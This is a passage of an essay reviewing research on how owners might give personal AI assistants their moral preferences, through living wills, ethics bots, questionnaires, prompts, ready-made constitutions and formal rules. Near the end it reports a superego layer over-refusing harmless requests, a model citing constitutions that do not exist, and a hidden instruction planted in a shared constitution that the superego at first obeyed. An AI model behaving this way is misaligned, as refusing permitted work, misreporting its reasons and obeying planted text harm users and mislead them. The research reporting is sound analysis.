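Some of this gap may arise because people judge the same case differently at different times, as the kidney study showed. Even a perfect rule would then sometimes seem wrong. But this inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because participants in that study were inconsistent mostly on difficult choices, and many requests for someone's location must be easy to judge.

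People did better in field trials, where they used PeopleFinder day to day with their acquaintances and could review who had requested their location. Their rules agreed with their own verdicts 79 per cent of the time. They also tended to start with restrictive rules and relax them later. This is sensible with an unfamiliar device, and it suggests that the first version of a rule partly reflects how nervous its author is.

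Nineteen people are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, and sharing a location was a novelty in 2009. Many families now do it all day and may have clearer views about it. The general finding still applies well to an assistant that answers questions about its owner's whereabouts. It probably overstates people's ability to write moral rules in general, because PeopleFinder could only reveal a location or hide it. The assistant can also tell a partial truth or a white lie, and the owner would have to say when each is acceptable.

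### Living wills

A living will states which medical treatments a person would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. It can be written in ordinary language, and its readers are doctors and relatives, who have common sense and have often known the writer for decades. If notation were people's only difficulty with writing specifications, living wills should work well.

In *Enough* (2004), Fagerlin and Schneider reviewed the research on living wills and concluded that they do not reliably work. For one to work, people must have one, know what treatment they would want in an illness they have never had, and state this clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, who must understand it and act on it. Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that living wills met none of these conditions reliably. Only about 18 per cent of Americans had a living will, and almost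 a third of people's preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years.

In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, Ditto, Danks and colleagues (2001) tested whether people learn anything from reading advance directives. They recruited 401 patients aged 65 or over, each with the person they would want to make decisions for them, usually a spouse or child. The chosen person predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in each of nine illnesses, making 36 predictions in all.

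The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In one group, relatives made their predictions without a document. In the other four, they first read a document that the patient had just completed, which either listed the patient's wishes for particular medical situations or described more generally what made life worth living for them. Half of these relatives also discussed the document with the patient.

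Relatives who had a document in the patient's own words, in some cases with the patient there to explain it, did not make significantly more accurate predictions than relatives who had nothing. This was true for every illness and treatment. The discussions did make some pairs feel that the relative understood the patient better, namely those in which the patient had never completed such a document before.

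Relatives know something about a patient's wishes even without a document. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies and found that people predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reported that when relatives are wrong, they often seem to be describing what they would want themselves. A daughter who would want a ventilator may read her father's vague sentence about dignity and conclude that he would want one too.

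Some later evidence supports living wills. *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death* (Silveira, Kim and Langa, 2010) studied 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who had died between 2000 and 2006. Many had needed someone else to make medical decisions for them near the end of life because they no longer could. About two-thirds of this group had a living will or had formally named a person to decide, far more than the earlier figure for the whole population would suggest. Among those with living wills, 83 per cent of people who asked for limited care received it, and 97 per cent of those who asked for care aimed at keeping them comfortable got that.

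However, more than 90 per cent of the people with living wills had asked for limited care, so a doctor could have satisfied most of them without reading the documents, simply by assuming that they wanted it. The document matters most to someone who wants something unusual. Only ten people had asked for every possible treatment, and five of them received it. Ten cases prove very little, and the researchers relied on relatives' memories of what happened. Even so, an owner with unusual views about honesty would recognise the pattern, since the maker's default serves her worst.

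The two sets of results can be reconciled because they concern different tasks. A living will can settle a broad choice that its author has already made, such as whether to prolong life in all circumstances. The relatives in Ditto's study had a harder task, because they had to predict answers about particular treatments in particular illnesses. Fagerlin and Schneider thought living wills could help patients whose condition was clear, whose crisis was near and whose wishes were strong and specific. For most others they preferred a simple document that names someone to make the decisions. That person can respond to the facts as they arise instead of following rules written in advance.

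Living wills are in some ways a harder test than instructions for answering the front door. Few healthy people can imagine months on a ventilator, but almost everyone has had to put off an unwelcome visitor. People who write living wills also can't usually correct a reader's mistakes, because the documents take effect only when they can no longer speak for themselves. The woman with the headache will be up by the evening and can find out what the assistant told her mother. On the other hand, the documents in Ditto's study went to husbands, wives and children, while an assistant may know only what the woman has written about her family.

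## Can questionnaires or records of behaviour supply the specification instead?

The assistant could ask the woman questions and derive the rules from her answers, or study how she behaves, instead of relying on what she has written about her family. Both are kinds of elicitation, in which someone or something else draws out a person's preferences and records them. Software would write the specification, so she would need no formal language and would never have to work out what "not" applies to.

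### The case for an ethics bot

An "ethics bot", an idea from 2016, is a program that infers its owner's morality from records of her behaviour and instructs her other devices to follow it. Its proposers, who had driverless cars in mind, arrived at the idea by ruling out the alternatives.

The law gives a car some of the guidance it needs, such as speed limits, but it doesn't cover whether to let another driver into a queue. A community's shared values don't fill the gap, because people belong to more than one community and disagree on details. People who all want to protect the environment, for example, disagree about how slowly to drive for its sake, and their answers to pollsters vary with the wording and order of the questions. If a device belongs to one person, the remaining source of guidance is its owner, who could choose from a rich menu of moral options and add anything it left out.

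The proposers think such a menu would overwhelm her, and they cite privacy settings as evidence. Websites that had once let users only accept or reject a privacy policy began to offer a few choices. People complained that even Facebook's five main settings were complicated, while a Google representative spoke of offering up to a hundred options. Someone with several smart devices would face a menu for each.

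They expect people to tire, like a chess player who stops looking for the best move and makes any move. People also simplify their decisions. A car buyer compares price, fuel consumption and colour, and ignores dozens of other features. A donor checks what a charity does and whether it has a reputation for honesty, but not how much it spends on administration. Software can take every feature into account without tiring.

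A shorter menu might solve these problems, so the proposers need another argument against asking the owner. They argue that what people say about their values is a poor predictor of what they do. A man may say that he attends church regularly when he often plays golf during services and parks at the church only a few times a year. The bot would rely on his parking record.

An ethics bot would examine thousands of records, some public and some from the owner's computers, to build a profile of the owner's values. Its proposers assume that people bring the same basic values to shopping, driving and giving, so one profile could guide every device. The bot would update the profile regularly, and the owner could override it at any time. The proposers admit that nobody has built a sophisticated ethics bot, but argue that a weak one would be better than leaving devices without moral guidance.

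Their best argument is about burden. A hundred options on each of ten devices would mean a thousand decisions, and most people would give up well before the end. But this difficulty, which psychologists call choice overload, is an objection only to long menus, and people could still be asked fewer questions. Complaints about Facebook's settings also don't show that people were unable to choose. And ignoring most features of a decision isn't always a mistake. A donor who ignores a charity's change of leadership may not care who leads it, and a bot that took the change into account would then represent her less faithfully.

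### What a Prius reveals about its owner

The bot's proposers give the example of someone who buys recycled paper, drives a Prius hybrid, gives to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot infers that she cares about the environment, and tells her driverless car to buy cleaner fuel and use the air conditioning only in hot weather. In the published example, it also tells the car to idle its engine at stops. That wastes fuel, so the proposers presumably meant the opposite. An owner would want to see such an instruction before her car followed it.

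The bot's conclusion is probably right, since five signs support it, but most of them have other possible explanations. A Prius saves money on petrol, the nearest shop may stock only recycled paper, local food may taste better, and her city may have banned Styrofoam. The donation is the best evidence, because it costs her money and brings her little in return. A careful bot would give more weight to acts like that, but it would then learn most about people with money to give away. A neighbour who can't afford a car or a flight might leave a greener record than hers without caring about the environment.

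People also do things they disapprove of. The Prius owner may believe that flying is wrong and still fly to Spain every August. Economists who infer what people want from what they choose would say that she prefers the holiday, but she may think of it as giving in to temptation. The golfer could be a hypocrite or a believer who feels ashamed every Sunday. His parking record would be the same either way, but only the believer would be grateful to an assistant that refused to book the golf course.

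The proposers suggest that an owner could set the bot in advance to resist him, so that his car would refuse him control during a fit of road rage and mute the horn if he kept sounding it. They compare this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. This use of the bot is attractive, but it doesn't fit their argument, because the records of the man's driving show him sounding his horn, and the bot can learn that he wants it muted only if he says so. They also describe a man who learns from his bot that he has given less to charity than he thought, and tells his financial software to give more. He too puts the standard he professes above the record of his conduct.

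The same difficulty would arise at the front door, where a bot that learned from the woman with the headache would make her assistant as short with salespeople as she is. It would have little to learn from on other matters. Her telephone records show that she hasn't spoken to her brother for two years, but not that she wants him to hear the truth. Her messages might show that she told her mother "I'm fine" on the day of a migraine, from which the bot could infer that she is willing to tell her mother a white lie, but not whether she would let a machine tell one for her.

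The proposers cite the Nest thermostat as a simple ethics bot that people already use. It observed a household for a week and then adjusted the heating to suit it. Temperature is an unusually easy preference to learn, because anyone who is cold notices the mistake and can correct it. When the thermostat settled up to two degrees away from people's preferred temperature to save energy, many of them felt the error and overrode the setting. An owner whose assistant has misled a friend at the door gets no such signal, so she has no reason to override it.

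The bot would also need a great deal of private information. Its proposers reply that using one would be voluntary and that companies already hold much of this information. One data broker has up to 1,500 items on a person. They suggest encrypting the profile and protecting it by law like a medical record. That would help the owner, but the bot would also read messages from her mother and brother, who never agreed to any of this.

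### Sorting people into moral theories

A questionnaire needs no such records and can ask about matters that leave none. In a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) tested whether a questionnaire could fill in part of a Genet file, the format in which Rautenbach and Keet store a person's moral theory. Most people could not say whether they are Kantians, so the software had to infer this from their answers. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing the task that owners would face.

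Seakgwa built three versions of the tool. Each sorted people into utilitarianism, egoism, divine command theory or deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's.

The version based on psychology had 34 questions from published scales, including the utilitarianism scale that Kahane's team developed. One question asked how far people agreed that one can live a righteous life without knowing God's laws. To compare the scales, the program turned each scale's average into a percentage of the maximum, and it applied cut-off points to choose a theory.

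Another version asked people to judge 31 short scenarios about values such as care, fairness and loyalty. It then used weights from earlier research to estimate how willing each person would be to sacrifice one individual for the sake of others:

```
score = 3.25 − 0.21 × care − 0.09 × fairness + 0.04 × loyalty
             − 0.04 × authority − 0.16 × sanctity
```

A high score suggested utilitarianism and a low one deontology. Seakgwa first set the dividing line at 2.70, the average in the earlier research, but this produced implausibly few utilitarians, so the final version used 1.58. Nine people completed that version, and none scored above 2.16. It identified five utilitarians, but would have identified none with the original line. The results list the person who scored 2.16 as a deontologist, although that score is above the new line.

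The last version presented thought experiments and had the person choose which of four principles to apply to each. It selected the theory whose principle they chose most often, with extra questions to break ties.

Forty people started. Thirteen of them did not finish or failed checks that they were paying attention, and seven more did not complete the survey that followed. Of the 20 left, 17 were computing students and three belonged to an online group for South African philosophers. The survey asked them to rate a plain description of each theory from 1 to 5, which allows a simple check of whether people agreed most with the theory the software had assigned to them:

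| Version | People | Usability score | Theories assigned | Agreed most with assigned theory | Tied with another | Preferred another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scales | 3 | 79.2 | 3 utilitarian | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value scenarios | 9 | 71.4 | 5 utilitarian, 4 deontologist | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Thought experiments | 8 | 73.1 | 4 utilitarian, 2 deontologist, 2 egoist | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a short standard questionnaire about how easy software is to use, scored from 0 to 100. All three versions passed the threshold of 68 that Seakgwa took as acceptable, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. These are good results for a student project. However, only people who finished gave a rating, and most of them were studying computing. Someone could also enjoy answering every question and still get a result that misrepresents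 their ethics.

Half of the 20 participants agreed most with the theory Seakgwa's software assigned them, and another quarter rated it equal to a rival. The software therefore matched or tied for 15 participants, but a program that classified everyone as a utilitarian would have done so for 12. Two of the philosophers specialised in ethics, and both described themselves as some kind of utilitarian. The software classified both correctly, but the simpler program would have too.

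The survey also included new moral dilemmas, which matter more because a machine would use the theory to decide cases its owner had not considered. Of the 12 people who used the first two versions, only five gave answers that fitted their assigned theory best. Six gave answers that fitted another theory better, and one gave answers that fitted two theories equally well. The dilemmas may be partly to blame, since nobody had validated them beforehand. The figures for the third version are hard to use because some columns in the thesis appear to have been swapped. It reports utilitarian scores of 50 per cent on a scale with nine points, which would require four and a half points.

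Seakgwa relied mainly on correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Only two of the 24 correlations between the software's scores and people's later answers were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. One of the two was a perfect correlation of 1, between belief in divine authority and choices in religious dilemmas. It came from only three people, two of whom had identical scores on both measures, so the graph had just two distinct points, which always lie on a straight line.

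Another result doesn't depend on the software. Across all 20 people, agreement with the description of utilitarianism was almost uncorrelated with utilitarian choices in the dilemmas (−0.04). The correlation stays close to zero when the suspect columns are swapped back. If the theory people endorse in plain words doesn't predict their choices, a better questionnaire for identifying that theory would not help their machines much. Seakgwa suspects that most people have no single preferred theory, and Kahane's team concluded the same.

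Twenty participants are too few to settle the matter. By Seakgwa's own calculation, groups of eight or nine would reliably reveal only correlations of about 0.9, while Kahane's team, with 960 people, had found none above 0.40. Software errors also lost one answer from each user of two of the versions and cut off part of one question. Even without these errors, the software could not have correctly classified a participant whose views lay outside the four theories.

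Seakgwa argues that sorting people imperfectly might still be better than giving every machine the same theory. The comparison with the all-utilitarian program slightly supports this, by a margin of three people out of 20, but it doesn't show that any of them would have liked how a machine acted on the result.

### From answers to dispositions

Perhaps the machine could use a record of how a person tends to act in particular kinds of situation instead of a theory. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) try to create such a record in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*. They call these tendencies dispositions, a word philosophers also use for the fragility of glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks. Likewise, a person can be helpful on a day when nobody needs help. They deal only with "soft ethics", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for what people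 should do beyond what the law requires. The machine's maker remains responsible for legal and other fixed limits.

The method starts with a questionnaire of thirteen everyday scenarios. In one, the queue-number machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbers on cards by hand. Do you stop to help? In another, you pass a private park with ripe fruit on the trees, an open gate and nobody around. Do you go in and take some? After answering yes or no, you rate four reasons from 1 to 5. In the 2024 version, these are the effects on others, the effects on yourself, your personal experience and respect for the law.

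The software is supposed to apply the answer to other scenarios that test the same reasons. There are four reasons, and a scenario either tests each one or doesn't, so there are 2⁴, or 16, categories of scenario. Before applying an answer, the software has to check that it fits the reasons given, so that it can ignore careless replies. Donati and colleagues (2024) assumed this check existed and described how it should behave, but did not build it. For example, it should reject the answer if someone refuses to help the clerk but rates the effects on others a 4. Yet that person might have refused out of concern for others, because an extra pair of hands would slow the queue down.

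*Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) supplies a possible check and makes the rest of the method more exact. A designer describes each situation as a list of true or false features, such as "private property" and "no one observing". The designer also scores each possible action on its effects on others, its effects on oneself, its fit with social norms and its fit with personal experience. Taking the fruit scores 1, 4, 1 and 3 on these measures, and leaving it scores 5, 2, 5 and 4.

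Suppose a user takes the fruit and rates the four reasons 1, 5, 1 and 5. To compare this with the designer's numbers for taking it, the software takes the smaller number in each pair and adds them up, then does the same with the larger ones and divides:

```
(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9 / 12 = 0.75
```

Identical ratings would score 1. The answer passes because it scores above 0.7, the threshold in this example. The software records that, in this situation and given these two options, the user chooses the action with the profile 1, 4, 1, 3.

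When the user's assistant later meets a new situation, such as a person in a wheelchair who would benefit from swapping places in an electronic queue, it looks for a recorded situation with similar features and options. It then picks the action whose profile most resembles that of the earlier choice. Donati and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the resemblance and leave whoever builds the product to choose among them.

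This has an advantage over a moral theory because the profile can hold different tendencies for different circumstances, so someone who helps strangers but ignores social norms needs no label. But the numbers also reflect the designer's opinions. Suppose a woman takes the fruit because it would otherwise rot and she plans to share it. She might rate the reasons 4, 2, 1 and 3, which gives a score of 7/12, or 0.58. The software discards her answer because her reasons aren't the ones the designer expected, so her profile omits a considered moral view.

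The four numbers also don't measure honesty or promise-keeping. Telling a worried mother a comforting lie and telling her a gentle truth could both earn a 5 for effects on others. The two might differ mainly in how well they fit social norms, and families have different norms about white lies. Donati and colleagues reply that a finer set of reasons would make it harder to apply an answer to new cases. That is true, and the same trade-off makes short rules both useful and wrong. With only thirteen scenarios, the software would have to apply answers to new cases most of the time.

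The method also assumes that people behave consistently in similar situations. Donati and colleagues accept that people sometimes don't, and say that something has interfered with the disposition, as stress might stop a kind person from being kind. An owner would probably want her assistant to ignore the stress. But the questionnaire asks what she would do, not what a machine should do for her, so it has the same weakness as the ethics bot. Someone who admits to taking fruit from an open garden may not want a device that treats other people's property the same way.

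There is no evidence yet of how often the profiles would be right. The 2024 paper works through invented examples, and the 2026 paper presents a formal model with no data from users. A simple test would be to have people answer the thirteen scenarios, show them what an assistant with their profile would do in thirty new ones, and ask whether they approve.

### Correcting a draft

The ethics bot proposal also includes a more modest option, in which an owner starts from the profile her bot has drafted and changes what she dislikes. This would surely be much less tiring than writing a profile from scratch, as the proposers think. It would also let her use her stated values to correct the record of her behaviour, as the angry driver needed to do.

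She can only correct a draft that she understands. Most owners won't know whether to object to the label "utilitarian", and a list of profiles like 1, 4, 1, 3 would be even harder to judge. A draft made of particular cases would be easier. One case might be that if her brother rings while she is resting, the assistant will tell him that she can't come to the door. She could see at once that this might mislead him.

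But people often accept what is already on the page, as many did in the Swedish park. An owner who skims forty drafted cases may approve several that she would never have written. The software could include deliberate mistakes to check how carefully she reads. If she approves one of these, such as a case in which the assistant tells her mother that she has moved to Portugal, the software should ask her to review the list again.

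## Does writing in plain language solve the problem?

An owner who finds all this reviewing tedious can now tell the machine what she wants in ordinary language. Assistants such as Alexa+ and Gemini run on language models, programs that have learned to read and write ordinary sentences from enormous amounts of text. If the woman with the headache types "Don't pester my elderly neighbours", her assistant will ring the young couple opposite instead of Mr and Mrs Hill the next time a parcel goes astray.

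She needs no tags, quotation marks or list of permitted words, so she can protect moths as easily as ladybirds. She also no longer has to use "and" and "or" the way a programmer does. A language model will almost certainly understand, as a house-sitter would, that "Wake me for family and emergencies" means either one, and will wake her for the fire next door.

Plain language doesn't remove the difficulties that don't come from the notation. She still has to know whether she minds someone asking the Hills to take in a parcel. She has to foresee the night her bathroom floods and the water comes through their ceiling. And she has to find out whether the assistant did what she meant. Living wills are written in plain language for human readers, and they often fail for the same reasons.

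Plain language also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. An owner who wrote "moth" in the ladybird file at least got an error. A language model accepts almost any sentence and fills the gaps with its own interpretation. It has to decide how old "elderly" is and whether one polite call counts as pestering, and it may do so without telling the owner. She may find out only when Mrs Hill, who is 71 and likes company, asks why nobody told her about the street party.

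### The instructions people already write

The large AI companies already give users a box for standing instructions. *Offscript* (2025), a paper on checking whether models follow such instructions, lists them as one of four common ways to personalise an assistant, along with chat history, ready-made styles and personal details. Users can describe their background and how they want the model to sound or behave, and an owner could put her moral rules there too.

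There seems to be no public count of how many people fill in the box. *Offscript* notes that researchers have studied how people use it less than they have studied which prompts work. For *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), Clark and colleagues collected instructions that people had posted on four Reddit forums about ChatGPT, Claude and OpenAI. People who discuss chatbot settings on Reddit are hardly typical owners, yet the study found ten recurring problems in how they told the model what they wanted. Their instructions concerned how to find and present information, which is surely easier to describe than how to treat a brother.

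*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of how people customise chatbots, summarises some smaller experiments. In one, 22 people created AI companions that included a friend, a psychologist, a roommate and an electric dog. In another, people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. This may make them slower to notice when it has misunderstood them.

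### Prompts, rules and labelled examples

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared writing a prompt, a plain-language description of what a model should do, with two other ways to instruct software without programming. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, and asked them to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Participants had to build filters to remove the comments they didn't want.

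Each participant first sorted 100 real comments into "keep" and "remove". They then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three systems, in random order. With one, they labelled more comments and the software learned from the labels. With another, they wrote rules about words and phrases, such as removing any comment that contained both an insult and the name of a political party. With the third, they wrote prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 to apply. The researchers scored each filter against the participant's original 100 verdicts, so they measured something very close to fidelity.

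The table shows how the prompts did against the other two methods, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the differences that were statistically significant.

| Measure | Prompts against rules | Prompts against labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted comments that the filter caught (recall) | +23.2* | +20.5* |
| Removed comments that really were unwanted (precision) | −2.3 | +7.4 |
| Recall and precision combined (F1 score) | +10.5* | +14.1* |
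| All comments handled correctly (accuracy) | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts performed best. They relied on the F1 score because participants wanted to keep most comments. The last row is a reason for caution. On average, 35 of a participant's 100 comments were unwanted, so prompts caught about eight more of them than rules did. Since accuracy was the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. A YouTuber might gladly lose eight harmless comments to get rid of eight vile ones, but an assistant that interprets "salespeople" this broadly might turn away someone returning its owner's wallet.

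Prompts were also quick to write and then hard to improve. On average, participants reached 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes. After that they mostly added new kinds of unwanted comment. Many found it harder to make their existing descriptions more exact. One participant could only guess why the filter had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Several wanted the model to tell mild insults from cruel ones but couldn't describe the difference. Some of them ended up listing forbidden words or pasting in examples, so they were writing rules and labelling comments inside the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of people designing chatbots, who often achieved about 80 per cent of what they wanted and then struggled with the rest.

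No method was a clear favourite overall, and the best one depended on what the person knew about their own preferences. Those with clear, general views found prompts easiest. Those who wanted to avoid a particular topic, such as a bombing that had affected them, found it easiest to list the relevant words. Those who could recognise unwanted comments but not describe them preferred labelling, which participants also rated the least demanding and least frustrating of the three.

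GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer baffling mistakes. A person would still have to tell it which insults she considers mild. The participants were also students working on a single topic, and choosing which comments to see is partly a matter of taste. But an owner's rules about honesty would often depend on distinctions like the one between mild and cruel insults, where these participants got stuck.

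### Interviews by a language model

A model's questions can also raise cases its user has not thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) with 388 people and three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, what a valid e-mail address looks like, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

The moral task had 121 participants. Thirty spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about when stealing bread is acceptable. The others spent the time answering questions from GPT-4, which gave some of them cases to judge and asked others yes-or-no or open-ended questions. It asked one person whether stealing was ethical if you could afford the bread but the shop was closed. The person said no, because you would damage the shop. Afterwards, all participants judged a set of new situations. GPT-4 read what each person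 had written and estimated how likely they were to approve of the theft in each situation.

Answers to yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three subjects, but the difference in the moral task was not statistically significant. With about thirty people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. They also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated, which is useful to an owner who has to plan for unusual situations such as floods and street parties.

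The e-mail task shows why a written statement may be a bad guide even to a simple preference. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On average, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments of e-mail addresses slightly less well with their written descriptions than without them, though the difference may have been chance. If people misdescribe their views on e-mail addresses, which involve no pride or guilt, they can easily misdescribe their views on honesty.

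An interviewer may also change the views it is supposed to record. Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no sign of this. But they compared the groups' overall answers, so they could have missed people who shifted in opposite directions. They also had GPT-4 play participants, including Kantians and utilitarians. It imitated people well in the other two tasks but not in the moral one, so a manufacturer would have to test its moral questions on real owners, even if simulated ones were cheaper.

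The interviewer also has to decide what to ask next. In active learning, software chooses the question whose answer is likely to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tested this method in simulations. It made the questioning more efficient when the simulated answers contained small random errors, but could make it less efficient when the underlying preferences were very unstable. The method also depended on a correct assumption about how people decide. If the woman follows a few yes-or-no rules but the software is designed for someone who weighs everything together, it may choose the wrong questions. Active learning should therefore help most when an owner's preferences are already stable.

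Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview people about their values instead of particular cases. They recruited 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected. If that didn't help, it could ask for a story from the participant's life or about someone they admired.

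GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. Nearly all of them (97 per cent) got as far as a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder". The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. These are excellent results on the tests of competence and burden.

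The cards can also separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three that might all be called honesty. One is about admitting the limits of what you know, another about speaking in a way that feels true to yourself, and the third about noticing how others might misinterpret your words. An owner who chose the third would give her assistant important guidance, because it counts against telling her brother that she isn't available. The assistant still couldn't tell from the card whether her mother may be told a comforting lie.

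The fidelity of the cards is harder to judge. The researchers wanted to combine many people's values into guidance for one model, so they had no need to test whether a machine that followed one person's card would please that person. Feeling represented by a card is weaker evidence, since people in the Swedish park had defended opinions they never gave, and a fluent card based on one's own words must be even easier to accept. In another test, participants saw cards that others had written about the same question or a different one, and said which were wise to apply. They chose 38.2 per cent of the cards about the same question and 38.3 per cent of those about a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many of the cards are so general that they suit any question and would give an assistant little guidance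 on a particular one.

### Ready-made constitutions

An owner who doesn't want to write or be interviewed could adopt a text that someone else has written. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that offers "constitutions", written sets of principles for an AI system to follow, including ones for vegans, for people who keep Jewish dietary law and for schools. The user picks some and sets how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). Before the assistant acts, a second program called the superego compares its plan with the chosen constitutions. It can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. A "universal ethical floor" forbids serious harm whatever the user's settings.

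This is a morality menu with several pages of prose behind each slider, so it can cover far more than MOBO's nine switches. But the woman with the headache would have trouble choosing a number. If she sets an honesty constitution to 4, which Watson and colleagues describe as a strong recommendation, she can't tell from the number whether the assistant may tell her mother a white lie. That depends on how the model interprets both the text and the number.

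In safety tests, the prototype raised the rate at which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused a set of harmful requests from 52.6 to 99.4 per cent. But the tests used only the ethical floor, which the developers wrote, so the results don't show whether the system follows a user's own choices. Watson and colleagues planned to survey users about that but report no results.

One part of the testing does bear on how well people can write rules in plain language. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the superego at first refused about 52 per cent of requests that the test's designers considered harmless, compared with 2.27 per cent without it. Watson and colleagues thought many of these refusals were sensible, but others came from assumptions they hadn't intended. For example, the superego treated people who wanted to automate their own e-mail as possible impersonators. The developers added a sentence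 saying that anyone with access to an account may use it, along with a few similar clarifications. After two main revisions, refusals of harmless requests fell to the same 2.27 per cent as without the superego.

Watson and colleagues rightly present this as a strength of plain language, since they corrected the system without programming. But these specialists had not thought to say that people may use their own e-mail, and they learned that something was wrong by using a large set of requests with known answers. An owner will leave out similar things, and she has no test set to reveal them.

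Long texts also cause problems. When the developers loaded 28 constitutions at once to plan a picnic, the model referred to only a few of them. It also justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed. An owner who read that explanation would wrongly think her assistant had considered her values with unusual care.

The prototype includes a marketplace where people can publish constitutions and adapt each other's. This would save owners a lot of work, but few would read every line they adopted. In an experiment, the developers hid an instruction in one constitution for the superego to ignore requests on a certain topic and have the assistant write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first and showed suspicion only after repeated attempts. Someone with a product to sell could hide a more harmful instruction in the same way.

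### Translation into formal rules

A machine could translate an owner's sentences into a formal language before acting on them. Other software could then apply the rules the same way every time, which a language model may not do even when it interprets them correctly. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype for this, with examples from driverless cars, elderly care and firefighting.

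The user first uploads two files that describe the robot's task and the actions available to it, then adds background and general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific rules in English and explains why it wrote each one. The user can add, delete or change rules, and rates the importance of the ethical features in them, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. Next, the model translates the rules into an extension of PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The user reviews this code on a page that also shows the English rules. Finally, a planning program makes a plan for the robot, which the user sees beside the plan it would have made without the ethical rules.

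In the finished code, ethics takes the form of costs on the robot's actions. The fragment below, which is invented, shows how a rule about white lies might look:

```
(:action say-owner-is-out
  :parameters (?v - visitor)
  :precondition (and (at-door ?v) (at-home owner))
  :effect (and (answered ?v) (increase (total-cost) 4)))
```

These four lines allow the robot to tell any visitor that the owner is out when she is at home, and they give that action a cost of 4. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, so whether the robot will lie depends on the costs of the alternatives, which are elsewhere in the file. Even an owner who could read the notation couldn't tell from these lines alone whether the robot would lie to her mother.

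The translation needs checking. Zhong and colleagues report that an earlier test of the method, with a DeepSeek model, generated code successfully 82.2 per cent of the time. They don't explain in this paper whether success means that the code ran or that it did what the English rule said. They call the results "not exceptional" and expect later versions to need less human intervention, which seems likely as models improve. For now, the method relies on a person to review the code, and they assume that this person knows PDDL. They admit that the experts they have in mind, such as specialists in elderly care, probably won't know it, and an ordinary owner certainly won't.

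### Checking a translation that one cannot read

People often rely on translations they can't read. Someone buying a house abroad may sign a contract in a foreign language and pay a second translator to put it back into their own. Similarly, an owner could have software paraphrase her formal rules in plain English. A separate model that is given only the code should write the paraphrase. If the model that wrote the code also paraphrases it, with her original sentence still in its context, it may just repeat that sentence, which would hide any mistake in the code.

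She could read a paraphrase in a minute and might catch a gross error, such as the consent rule that came out backwards. She would be less likely to notice where a model had filled a gap. "Avoid disturbing older neighbours" sounds like what she wrote, whatever age cutoff the model used. A better paraphrase would state such choices explicitly, and she would object at once if she read "I treat everyone over 65 as elderly, and I never call them for any reason."

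Test cases show her what the rules do instead of how they sound. Suppose that her assistant would act against her wishes in a proportion *p* of all situations, and that she checks *n* situations chosen at random. If she recognises every mistake she sees, the chance that she finds none is:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

If the assistant is wrong one time in twenty, she needs 59 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. At nine seconds each, this takes about nine minutes. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, she needs 2,995 cases and about seven and a half hours. Random cases are therefore useful for finding common mistakes but impractical for finding rare ones, including the violent former partner at the door. Somebody has to choose the rare cases deliberately. A language model can help with this, as GPT-4 did when it invented awkward situations in the interviews about bread.

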